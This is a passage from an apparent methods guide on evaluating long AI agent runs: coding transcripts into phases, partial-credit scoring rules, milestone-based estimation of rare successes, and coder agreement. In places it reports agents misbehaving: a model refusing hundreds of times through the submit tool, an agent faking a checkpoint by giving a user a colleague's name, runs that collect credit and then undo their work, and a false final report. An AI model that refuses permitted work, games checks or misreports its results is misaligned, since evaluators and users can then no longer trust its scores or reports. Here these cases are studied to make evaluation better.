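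The evaluator can avoid most of these problems by asking only whether the agent reached M5, and whether it revised its conclusion if the rerun did not fit. Under this rule, an agent gets full credit for one good check and no credit for superficial checks, even if it makes twelve. The rule relies on a tool call and its result, so it also works for models whose reasoning is hidden.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that developers could reward some of these elements during training. That might improve reasoning, but it would also weaken the codes as evidence, since a model could learn to write "let me double-check" without checking anything. A trace can also be coherent without reflecting what produced the answer. In Run B, for example, the agent could have argued coherently for blaming the library version.

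## Coding actions and phases in long agent runs

An agent's tool calls and their results show what it did, no matter how persuasive its reasoning sounds, and a program can do much of the coding. Deciding what an action was for is harder, because the same command can help find a fault or confirm its repair.

### Which unit to code

The smallest useful unit is usually one tool call. A *turn* is one output of the model, which may contain reasoning and several calls. A *phase* is a series of turns with the same aim, such as finding the cause of a problem. If the agent starts sub-agents, each one can also be a unit.

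The right unit to code depends on what the evaluator is looking for. Coders can identify a timeout from a single call, but they may need the whole transcript to notice that a report contradicts an earlier result. Judge models often perform poorly on long inputs, especially when counting. Dubois and colleagues suggest using whole transcripts for an overview and then smaller pieces for precise questions.

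Turns show the order of an agent's actions but not how long each took. One turn may list the files in a folder while the next starts hours of training, so an agent that spends 30% of its turns on a phase may spend far more or less than 30% of its time there. Labels for sub-agents can also be misleading because Transect, by default, bases them on the instructions the sub-agents received. A sub-agent that was asked to survey the literature but spent its run debugging still counts as a literature sub-agent.

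### What a program can extract

A program can count tool calls, find exact repeats, add up tokens and detect standard error messages such as "command not found". It can record when a run reached its limit or a person stepped in. These facts need little interpretation, but the program can only find what the scaffold logged, so a tool may have failed even if the log doesn't show it.

Someone has to judge whether an agent has given up without saying so, whether an action carries out the plan before it, and whether a repair addresses the cause. A program can settle some easier cases with rules that combine a command with its context. For example, it might label a test as part of the search for a bug if the test comes before the first edit, and as a check on the repair if it comes afterwards.

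### What separates successful runs from failed ones

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 runs by three software repair agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They sampled 40 runs from each agent, including about ten successful ones. They divided each run into steps consisting of a thought, an action and a result, for a total of 2,822 model interactions.

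They sorted the actions into eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. They left out the approximately 8% of actions that fitted none of these. They then looked for common sequences of four actions. In RepairAgent's successful runs, fixes alternated with exploring and explaining, while its failed runs often contained one fix after another. OpenHands's failed runs had more repetitive searching, or repeated fixing and testing with nothing in between.

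The researchers also hand-labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring thoughts, actions and results. The table shows the percentage of relevant pairs given each of several labels, with successful runs first and failed runs second.

| Relationship | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action does not match the thought | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.8 |
| The action repeats the previous one | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0 / 7.3 |
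| The result does not affect the next action | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| The next action changes direction | 26.1 / 16.7 | 28.6 / 23.3 | 19.5 / 21.2 |

For two agents, successful runs change direction more often than failed ones, perhaps because an agent has to stop searching before it can start repairing. Mismatches between thought and action are rare but can waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent set out to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available by step 6, but the run continued to step 38.

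These are correlations, and the agents' designs account for some of them. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful runs 22, partly because it keeps trying until it finds a fix, stops early or reaches its 40-step limit. Longer runs also have more chances to go wrong, which probably helps explain why 12 of its 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with 1 of the 10 successful ones. AutoCodeRover is designed not to test its patches, so a coder who deducted credit for missing tests would be scoring the scaffold. The percentages are weak evidence about current agents, since RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, but the categories are more likely to remain useful.

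### Turning a run into a graph

Hand-labelling is too slow for thousands of runs. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the work with Graphectory, which turns a run into a graph. Each node is a distinct action (a command with its arguments), and arrows show the order of the actions. When the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to that action's existing node, so repetition appears as a loop, unlike a return in Newell and Simon's problem behaviour graph.

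Liu and colleagues calculate six measures from the graph, including *node count*, the number of distinct actions, and *loop count*, the number of times the agent repeats an action. They describe two runs that repaired the same bug. One took 15 steps, with 13 distinct actions and two loops. The other took nine steps with no loops but was less careful, because the agent never ran a test before it submitted the patch.

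Graphectory also assigns each action to a phase: localization (finding the bug), patching, validation or "general". Two researchers and GPT-5 independently labelled the available commands, and the researchers then wrote rules for commands that could belong to several phases. For example, running a Python script counts as localization before the first patch and as validation after it.

The researchers applied this to 4,000 runs, in which two scaffolds, each paired with four models, attempted 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Analyzing them took less than four minutes. Successful runs nearly always ended in validation, while failed ones often ended in localization or patching. Failed runs also tended to have larger graphs and more loops, but most of these differences were not statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4, which tested its patches extensively even when it succeeded.

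Claude Sonnet 4 was the strongest of the four models, but it showed more of the patterns the researchers class as inefficient localization, such as viewing the same file again. Graphs were also larger for harder tasks. Deducting points for every loop would therefore penalize some useful checking and lower scores on harder tasks, even for agents that handled them well.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether interrupting bad patterns helps. They chose 86 cases in which SWE-agent had repeatedly gone in circles or skipped a phase, and ran them again with a program that warned the agent and sometimes undid its last step. The number of solved cases rose from about 9 to about 19. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the comparison favours the warnings because, without them, a case counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all of the repeated runs that showed the problem.

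Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, report that the logs averaged 35,664 lines, while the graphs averaged about 35 nodes. They also found that the length of a thought was a poor guide to the complexity of the reasoning, because agents sometimes ran complicated series of commands after a brief thought and wrote long thoughts before trivial ones.

### Coding a stretch of the invented task

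Here are eight steps from the invented run that passed, coded by action and phase. The table leaves out the steps in which the agent wrote its own scripts.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Action | Phase by Graphectory's rules | Phase by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `python evaluate.py` | Stops with an error | Evaluate | Localization | Set-up |
| 2 | Edit `load_data.py` | Replaces an outdated function | Edit | Patching | Set-up |
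| 3 | `python evaluate.py` | 94% | Evaluate | Validation | Reproduction (M1) |
| 4 | `python evaluate.py --data fresh` | 81% | Evaluate | Validation | Reproduction (M2) |
| 5 | `python compare_files.py data/train data/test` | 1,368 identical files | Compare | Validation | Diagnosis (M3) |
| 6 | `python remove_overlap.py` | Deletes 1,368 files from `data/train` | Delete | Validation | Repair (M4) |
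| 7 | `python train.py` | Saves a new model | Train | Validation | Confirmation |
| 8 | `python evaluate.py` | 81% | Evaluate | Validation | Confirmation (M5) |

Liu and colleagues wrote their rules for software bugs. Applied here, the rules wrongly count the small edit in step 2 as the repair and label everything after it as validation, including the search for the leak. An evaluator could write new rules, such as counting any comparison of the two folders as diagnosis, but those would miss the diagnosis if an agent found the leak by reading the code that divides the data. It is reasonable to use a program to code the actions, a judge model to code their purposes, and a person to check a sample.

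The stretch has a node count of 6 and a loop count of 2, because steps 3 and 8 repeat step 1. Both repeats are useful, because step 3 shows that the code now runs and step 8 confirms the repair. In Run A, the agent keeps trying slightly different versions of a failing command. Graphectory treats each version as a new action, so 50 versions would produce 50 nodes and no loops. Run A would look more efficient than the run that passed if they were judged by loop count alone.

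The purposes in the last column are also interpretations. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) point out that a transcript records what an agent did but does not by itself show why. They warn against both merely counting tool calls and reading a motive into every move. "Diagnosis" in step 5 should mean that the comparison could reveal the cause. A coder can check this from the call and its result.

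### Refusals hidden behind a pass rate

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) coded its 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts in several ways. Its researchers read some of the failed runs, then used programs to measure message lengths and tool use across the whole set.

About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate was therefore a poor measure of its ability, since it had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts.

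Other models gave up gradually, writing longer messages and making fewer tool calls as a task went on. One wrote a long message, beginning "My dearest friend", to explain why it could not continue. To find such cases, AISI had GPT-4.1 look for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". GPT-4.1 was more reliable checking one message at a time than reading whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30.

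The choice of unit also affected how common refusals appeared. A text search found a standard refusal in 10% of the transcripts from a model called B5, but GPT-4.1 flagged almost none of that model's messages. These results could both be correct, because GPT-4.1 checked only some of the transcripts and AISI reported the share of *messages* flagged. One refusal among several hundred messages would barely raise that share.

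AISI only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels. The study shows that B4's pass rate was misleading but gives no corrected figure, because AISI does not know how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had tried them all.

### One research run, turn by turn

AISI later helped develop Transect, which puts facts extracted by a program and labels assigned by a judge model on a single timeline. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on the research run of almost 13 million tokens. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, had to develop a method for detecting when changes in incoming data would make a model less accurate, without flagging harmless changes, and then write a paper about the method.

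The run belongs to a series that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call *shadow evaluations* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. In the two main runs, the agents completed all the engineering, but the authors firmly rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Those agents used Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores do not apply to the run in Transect.

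Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 code each of the lead agent's 580 outputs as one of ten research activities or "Other". They gave Claude up to three outputs on either side as context. Claude coded every output five times, and they kept the most frequent label. All five labels matched for 474 outputs (81.7%), which measures Claude's consistency but not its accuracy. "Reflecting" and "Evidence interpretation" were among the less stable labels.

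The timeline begins with a long period of setting up permissions and tools, when a human operator often steps in. In the middle, the agent switches between building a benchmark, evaluating models, and trying to disprove its own claims. The last part is mostly writing and self-review.

Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising", compared with 56 for "Reflecting" and 27 for "Evidence interpretation". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the agent was planning to derive theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed, and gave the work to a sub-agent. Pilditch and colleagues leave open whether the agent formed few hypotheses or the judge model missed some in outputs that were mainly about something else, since each output could have only one label.

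Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. The agents in their main runs proposed ideas that the original authors found similar to their own first approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after weak tests. If the agent in Transect behaved similarly, a count of two would understate how many ideas it had, though the count might still correctly indicate that the agent spent little effort on them.

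Pilditch and colleagues also measured what the agents used tokens for. They counted "new-work" tokens, roughly the text that an agent wrote or processed for the first time.

| Activity | New-work tokens |
|---|---|
| Self-review | 7.8 million |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | about 2.2 million |
| Developing ideas for a solution | about 22,000 |
| All activities | 14.5 million |

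Self-review and writing together took about three quarters of the token total, nearly all of it in sub-agents. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the overall pattern: the agent may prefer manageable operational and writing tasks, the scaffold may support scientific work poorly, or some of the scientific reasoning may not appear in the transcript. Some work on ideas may also have been given other labels. Token counts are a poor measure of importance, because an idea can fit in a paragraph while every new reviewer has to read the whole manuscript.

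Other parts of the analysis used facts that programs could extract. Of the 46 references in the agent's paper, 20 were confirmed in public registries and another 8 had matching titles. Of the 69 in the human paper, 60 were confirmed and another 5 had matching titles. The agent's paper clearly needed more checking, although an unconfirmed reference is not necessarily invented.

A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the operator's 57 messages. The run had 129 phases, so a new one began every four or five outputs on average, and many messages would have had one soon after them by chance. The counts therefore don't show that the messages redirected the agent, and Pilditch and colleagues call them co-occurrences rather than effects.

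They call the whole analysis descriptive because it covers only one run and nobody compared the judge model's labels with independent expert labels. Claims about the agent's research ability would require several attempts at several tasks, expert labels and a statistical model of how results vary between runs. Coding each of the 580 outputs five times does not support such claims, since all 2,900 labels come from the same run. To find out whether the scaffold discouraged new ideas, they suggest rerunning the task with a changed scaffold, for example one that requires the agent to compare several methods before writing.

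### How an analyst's choices can change the findings

Another analyst could code the same run differently without making an obvious mistake. Choosing among three judge models, two rubrics, three units of coding and two amounts of context gives 36 possible analyses. If an analyst tries several and publishes only the most striking result, readers cannot tell how much it depends on those choices.

The count of two hypothesising outputs could easily change. It might be higher under a rubric that allows several labels per output, or under a broader definition than Transect's, which requires the agent to propose a new mechanism, approach or explanation. Showing the judge model three later outputs can clarify what an output was for, but it can also lead the judge to read a later development into an earlier remark. The judge and the agent were the same model, and a different judge might have given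 different labels. Asking the judge five times could not reveal mistakes that it makes every time.

Here is what an evaluator should record so that others can check the result:

| Choice | How it can change a finding | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt by default, which can hide failures | All runs and the rule for selecting them |
| Unit | A refusal can affect many transcripts but few messages | How the transcript was divided and what each percentage is a share of |
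| Rubric | Allowing one label per turn hides secondary activities | Definitions, examples, revisions and the transcripts used to write them |
| Context | Shortened excerpts can omit the decisive result | The exact text that the judge model received |
| Judge model | Another model may apply the same rubric differently | Model version, prompt, settings and every individual answer |
| Combining labels | A majority label hides disagreement and missing answers | The voting rule, ties and failures to answer |

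The evaluator should also keep the original transcripts, the analysis code and the software versions. Other people can then use the judge model's stored answers to recalculate the results without calling the model again. Calling it again tests whether it gives the same labels a second time. For that test, the evaluator has to make sure that the software does not return saved answers, which would look like perfect consistency.

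Transect includes a test of whether category names influence the judge model. The test replaces names such as "Hypothesising" with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If the labels the judge model assigns change more than they do between ordinary repeats, the names may be influencing it. Even if they don't, the labels could still be wrong because the definitions may be poor.

For the invented task, the evaluator could use trial runs to settle the phase definitions and publish the tool calls beside the labels. A reader who thinks step 2 was already part of the repair could then relabel it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

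## Giving partial credit for milestones

After coders mark which milestones a run reached, the evaluator needs a rule for turning the marks into a score. Run B reached M1 to M5 and then submitted a false report. It could score anywhere from 0% to 83% depending on the rule, so the choice of rule can matter as much as the coding.

### Four ways to count

The simplest rule scores a run by its *furthest milestone*. If a task has k ordered milestones and the furthest one a run reached is number m, the score is m/k. Run B gets 5/6, or 83%. The rule ignores gaps, so an agent that finds the leak (M3) without reproducing the discrepancy (M2) gets the same 3/6 as one that did both.

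A *weighted share* counts only what the run reached:

```
score = (w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wk·rk) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)
```

Here r is 1 if the run reached the milestone and 0 if it missed it, and w is the milestone's weight. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks for agents, uses this formula and also allows r to be between 0 and 1. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight where a task needs it.

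Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, add a *completion bonus*. Their benchmark simulates a small software company, and its 175 tasks have checkpoints worth different numbers of points. Half of the score is the share of points earned, and the other half depends on passing every checkpoint:

```
score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available)
      + 0.5 × (1 if the run passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)
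```

An unfinished run therefore always scores below 50%, and Run B gets 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Under the formula, these figures imply that it earned about 48% of all points, and about 26% of the points on tasks it did not complete.

A *rubric tree* sorts the criteria under headings. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses one for each of 20 machine-learning papers that agents have to replicate from scratch. Each tree splits the overall goal into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. A judge model marks each of the resulting 8,316 requirements as pass or fail. Each heading gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the agent's score for that paper.

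A small tree for the invented task could look like this:

```
Gap explained, corrected accuracy reported
  Reproduction (weight 1): M1, M2
  Diagnosis    (weight 2): M3
  Repair       (weight 2): M4, M5
  Report       (weight 3): M6
```

M1 is half of a heading that has an eighth of the total weight, so it is worth 1/16 of the score. Run B gets credit for everything except the report, so it scores 5/8. Some trees also have a gate. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, separates critical criteria from the rest and applies them as a gate before averaging. If the evaluator made the report critical, a false report would set the whole score to 0, and Run B would fail as it did under the pass mark.

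The four rules can disagree about which run was better:

| Milestones reached (invented runs) | Furthest milestone | Equal-weight share | Share plus bonus | Rubric tree, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M5 (Run B) | 83% | 83% | 42% | 63% |
| M1 and M3 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 31% |
| M1 and M6, by guessing the cause | 100% | 33% | 17% | 44% |

The run in the last row passes the task, but only the furthest-milestone rule scores it higher than Run B. That rule also gives it the same score as a run that did all the work.

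The evaluator also has to decide whether a partly met milestone earns credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has two scores. The strict score counts a checkpoint only if every step in it is correct, while the looser one averages the fraction of correct steps. An agent that prints the list of duplicates and then ignores it meets only half the definition of M3, so it would get no credit for M3 under the strict score and half credit under the looser one.

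### Partial scores can reorder the models

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The agent has to find a secret string in each of 40 security challenges. The benchmark splits each challenge into *subtasks*, questions with their own answers, such as which file contains the account credentials. The agent gets the questions one at a time and may submit one answer to each.

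This gives three scores. The first is whether the agent solves the challenge without seeing the questions, the second is whether it answers the final question after working through the earlier ones, and the third is the fraction of questions it answers correctly. A different model led on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most challenges without the questions (17.5%), and GPT-4o solved the most with them (also 17.5%). OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest fraction of questions (46.8%), although it solved only 10% of the challenges without them.

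The questions are also hints. In the invented task, asking "Which images are in both folders?" would reveal most of M3. A subtask score therefore measures whether an agent can carry out steps that someone else has chosen, whereas coding milestones in an ordinary run measures whether the agent finds the steps itself, which is usually closer to the claim being tested.

Subtasks can stay informative after whole challenges have become too easy. According to *CT0* (2026), the best systems now solve more than 80% of a 33-challenge subset of Cybench when they get three attempts, so this score no longer separates the strongest ones. The strongest reference model still solves only 56.1% of the subtasks, with one attempt at each. The two figures are not comparable, and the subtask score is probably low partly because the subtasks have a much smaller budget.

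*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a more recent design for much longer work. It has 108 computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each has about 27 checkpoints on average. The graders check the final state of the computer, so the agent can do things in any order. These are three of the results from June 2026:

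| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 completed about 20 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 about 14, yet GPT-5.5 has the slightly higher partial score. Neither difference is large for that number of tasks, but the partial score alone would not have shown that Claude Opus 4.7 completed more of them. No model in the analysis completed any task that takes a person longer than 163 minutes, even though partial scores on those tasks stayed high.

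### Two agents that both pass 5% of the time

Suppose two agents, unrelated to Runs A and B, each attempt the data-leak task 20 times. The table shows how many runs reached each milestone and what share of those runs reached the next one.

| Milestone | Agent A: runs | Agent A: went on | Agent B: runs | Agent B: went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: run the code | 20 | 100% | 12 | 60% |
| M2: reproduce the discrepancy | 18 | 90% | 6 | 50% |
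| M3: locate the cause | 9 | 50% | 3 | 50% |
| M4: fix it | 6 | 67% | 2 | 67% |
| M5: confirm the fix | 3 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| M6: submit an accurate report | 1 | 33% | 1 | 100% |

Each agent passed one of its 20 runs, a pass rate of 5%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 25%, so the agents could still be very different. Each agent had 120 milestones to reach (6 in each of 20 runs). Agent A reached 57 (47.5%) and agent B reached 25 (20.8%), a difference of 26.7 percentage points with an approximate 95% interval of 11 to 42. Twenty runs are therefore enough to show from milestones, but not from pass rates, that agent A tends to get further.

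Agent A reached 32 more milestones than agent B, but 20 of those were M1 and M2, which are about getting the code to run and reproducing two numbers. Of the runs that reproduced the discrepancy, each agent found the cause in exactly half, so the higher total doesn't show that agent A is better at finding leaks. Agent B may just be bad at installing software, or it may be worse at everything, with only its luckiest runs reaching M2. The step from M2 to M3 is a better measure of finding leaks, but agent B has only six runs to judge by there.

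### Estimating a success that rarely happens

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to know a pass rate that is too low to measure directly. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 20 runs will almost certainly all fail. It is tempting to think that milestones solve this, because the rate for each stage is much higher than the rate for the whole task. But here is what happens when agent A's stage rates are multiplied together:

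```
20/20 × 18/20 × 9/18 × 6/9 × 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/20
```

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product must equal the 5% that the evaluator already had from the same 20 runs. The last factor still depends on only three of those runs.

The estimate improves only if the evaluator also starts runs from later stages. Suppose the evaluator starts agent A from the state just after M5 20 times, has it write the report each time, and tests every other stage the same way. Agent A succeeds 20, 18, 10, 13, 10 and 7 times at the six stages. Multiplying the six success rates gives an estimated 5.1% chance of completing the whole task, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the true rate were 5%, an estimate from 20 whole runs would have a standard error of 4.9 points.

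Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this *milestone method* in 2024 for estimating rare successes. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows why it reduces random error. If every stage gets as many attempts as the ordinary method would use for whole runs, the variance of the product of the stage pass rates is never larger than the variance of the ordinary pass rate. The proof uses an approximation for the variance of a product, but the inequality also holds without the approximation when the stages are sampled independently. The method needs more attempts in total, though each one covers only part of the task.

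Wrong starting states bias the results even when random error is lower. If an evaluator writes the starting state for the stage after M4 by hand, it might be a tidy folder with the duplicates removed and a short note about what happened. Agent A's own folder at that point might contain three half-edited scripts and a changed library version, so the tidy folder would make M5 look too easy. A handwritten state can also make M5 look too hard, because an agent that did not do the earlier work lacks whatever it would have learned from it.

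The evaluator can instead copy the state from one of the agent's own successful runs. This is more realistic, but if only three runs reached M5, every later attempt starts with the peculiarities of one of those runs. The copy should also include the remaining budget, because an agent that starts at M5 with all 50 steps has an advantage over one that used 45 to get there.

Multiplying the stages' success rates can give the wrong overall rate even when every stage is tested from a perfect starting state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a single hidden factor determines success at every stage. Suppose an agent understands a two-stage task 10% of the time, and always succeeds at both stages when it does but fails both otherwise. An evaluator who tests each stage separately would measure 10% for each and multiply them to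 get 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

### How the estimates compared with true solve rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. They chose tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, which should favour the method. They tested GPT-4o on six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 on four. They ran each task in full 100 times to find the true solve rate, then attempted each milestone 100 times, starting from randomly chosen successful runs of the previous one.

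They graded the whole runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The true rate then fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval for only one task in ten. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven, and the estimate was too low every time. These are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | True rate, strict grading | True rate, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
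|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The gap appears because agents can get the right answer without passing every milestone in the prescribed order, but the milestone method counts only the prescribed route. In a safety evaluation, underestimating an agent this way is worse than overestimating it, because it makes a dangerous task look harder for the agent than it is.

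Two of the seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which chance variation in the 100 whole runs could explain. The test also provides little evidence about rare successes, because only one of the ten tasks had a true rate below 20%, and the milestone method failed on that task even under strict grading.

The last column is for *expert best-of-N*, a second method from Phuong and colleagues for tasks on which the agent gets stuck. At each step the model writes several possible actions (16 in this test), and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If that action is number i, the step counts as having a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), and the estimate for the task is the product over all steps.

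All ten estimates were too low, most by a lot, and they had little relation to the true rates. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because it counts a step as 1/2 even when the model's first suggestion is good. An agent that needs eight steps and gets each one right at the first attempt receives 1/256, or 0.4%. That was the estimate for the doubling task, which the agent actually solves 96% of the time. Adding a trivial step to any task halves the estimate and leaves the true rate about the same. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula could convert the amount of expert help into a solve rate, because an easy task with many steps can need as much "help" as a hard one with few. An expert's picks may still show what an agent could do with some guidance, but they don't give the probability that it solves the task.

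Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing better estimators from research on rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach using *multilevel splitting*, which also approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Splitting produces fewer estimates of zero and often improves accuracy when over- and underestimates count equally. However, the paper deals with rare behaviours of language models and does not settle how to choose milestones when an agent can take many routes.

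Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examined what can be concluded from a record of complete failure. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. This record supports 97.5% confidence that such an agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task, but only if its number of attempts is limited. The limit is 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. The smaller limit may be more relevant, because real agents can often save their files and continue. Both limits assume that an agent working on its own is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was when starting from the state prepared for the test, which the test does not check.

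### Is partial credit worth having?

The best argument for partial credit is the comparison of agents A and B, which a pass rate could not distinguish without far more runs. Partial credit can also show progress earlier. If a new version of agent A found the leak in 14 runs instead of 9 but still passed only once, an evaluator watching for dangerous capabilities would want to know. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) argues for checking several times during a run, because repeated checks show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost. Explicit criteria also seem to help the judges. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a benchmark called Odysseys, in which scores from rubric checkpoints agreed with human ratings better than overall judgements of the run did.

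The weights are the most obvious weakness, since nothing in the invented task requires the report to have weight 3. Xu and colleagues had someone who had not written the tasks check that the points were consistent. Starace and colleagues set their weights with one of each paper's original authors, according to importance and not difficulty. Both procedures make the weights more defensible but not correct. Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't matter. Agent A reached every milestone at least as often as agent B, so no set of weights can put agent B ahead. If agent B had passed three times, a heavy enough weight on M6 would have reversed the order. Publishing the count for each milestone lets readers check whether different weights would change the ranking.

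Early milestones can also be too easy to reach. PaperBench (Starace et al.) gives credit for code that looks correct, for code that runs and for results that match the paper. It also has a cheaper version that grades only the code. o1's scores on that version correlated only weakly with its scores on the full benchmark (r = 0.48), so writing plausible code is evidently a poor guide to reproducing the results.

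Agents that take another valid route lose credit they deserve. This need not be a problem when there is only one route, as in the hacking challenges of *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), whose checkpoints come from published solutions. OSWorld 2.0 mostly avoids the problem by grading the final state, but M2 and M5 are things an agent does along the way, and the final folder may not show them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) instead credits the earlier checkpoints automatically if the final product is right. That rule is sensible for measuring useful output, but it is a bad way to measure diagnosis, because in the invented task it would give full marks to an agent that guessed.

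An agent can also reach a milestone without making the progress it represents. For example, it could satisfy M4 by reshuffling all the images as a routine step, which would remove the overlap even if the agent never noticed the leak. Xu and colleagues saw an agent that could not find the right colleague to message, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A checkpoint that tested only the recipient's name would have passed.

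An agent may also undo progress after getting credit for it. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) built pairs of runs with exactly the same real progress at the end, one honest and one designed to collect extra credit. A rule that credits any milestone the agent has ever reached gave the dishonest runs 0.252 more on average, and it detected none of the 14 cases in which an agent had undone its own work. In the invented task, an agent could remove the duplicates, collect the credit for M4 and put them back. The evaluator should therefore check M4 again at the end of the run. M2 needs checking only once, because an agent can't undo having reproduced a discrepancy.

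The objection I find hardest to answer is that some work is worthless until it is finished. An expense claim that nobody submits pays nothing, however many of its 27 checkpoints the agent passed. Run B does harm if a research group believes the report. A completion bonus or a gate lowers the score in such cases, but the evaluator still has to choose by how much, and a pass mark shows the same thing more clearly.

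### Which number to report first

The pass rate is the better main result if someone will use the agent's output without finishing or checking it. It should also come first when agents pass often enough for it to distinguish them over the available runs, since it needs no weights and is harder to inflate with easy steps. OSWorld 2.0 reports completion as the main result, with the partial score beside it.

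Partial credit is the better main score when nearly every run fails. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses a weighted share of subtasks as its main measure when the chance of repeated success is close to zero, and for very long tasks there may be little else to compare. Partial credit also suits work that a person will take over, because a colleague who inherits agent A's folder after M4 has much less left to do. PaperBench relies on partial credit the most. *AgentTime* (2026) notes in a comparison of benchmarks that PaperBench has a replication score but no rule for what counts as a pass.

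For a claim about one skill, such as finding data leaks, an evaluator should lead with the share of runs that reached M3 among those that reached M2, which suits the claim better than either number, and give the number of runs. For agent B the share is 3 out of 6, which is too few runs to say much. More runs that start from M2 would help, as long as the evaluator says where the starting states came from.

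## Measuring agreement between human and machine coders

Every rule for partial credit relies on the coders' marks being correct. In the rubric tree for the invented task, M3 (whether the agent located the cause) carries a quarter of the weight, so two coders who disagree only on M3 will score the same run 25 percentage points apart. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often coders disagree and whether a judge model codes well enough to replace some of them.

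### From a codebook to a fresh test

A *codebook* sets out the coding scheme in writing, with a definition of each code, rules for borderline cases and some examples. Near misses make useful examples. For M3, one could be the agent that prints the list of duplicates and then ignores it.

At least two coders practise on the same transcripts and discuss their differences, and the evaluator rewrites any rule that they interpret differently. The coders then code new transcripts without seeing each other's codes or a judge model's. The evaluator calculates agreement from this second round only. If agreement is too low, the evaluator revises the codebook again and the coders apply it to another set of new transcripts.

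Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) followed this procedure in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a study of conversations in which a chatbot helped people plan their careers. Two coders practised on 40 turns and revised the codebook. Both then coded 100 of the chatbot's turns and 100 of the participants', seeing the two turns before each one. These were about 1% of the study's 17,930 turns, but the precision of a reliability estimate depends on how many items both coders code, not on their share of the total.

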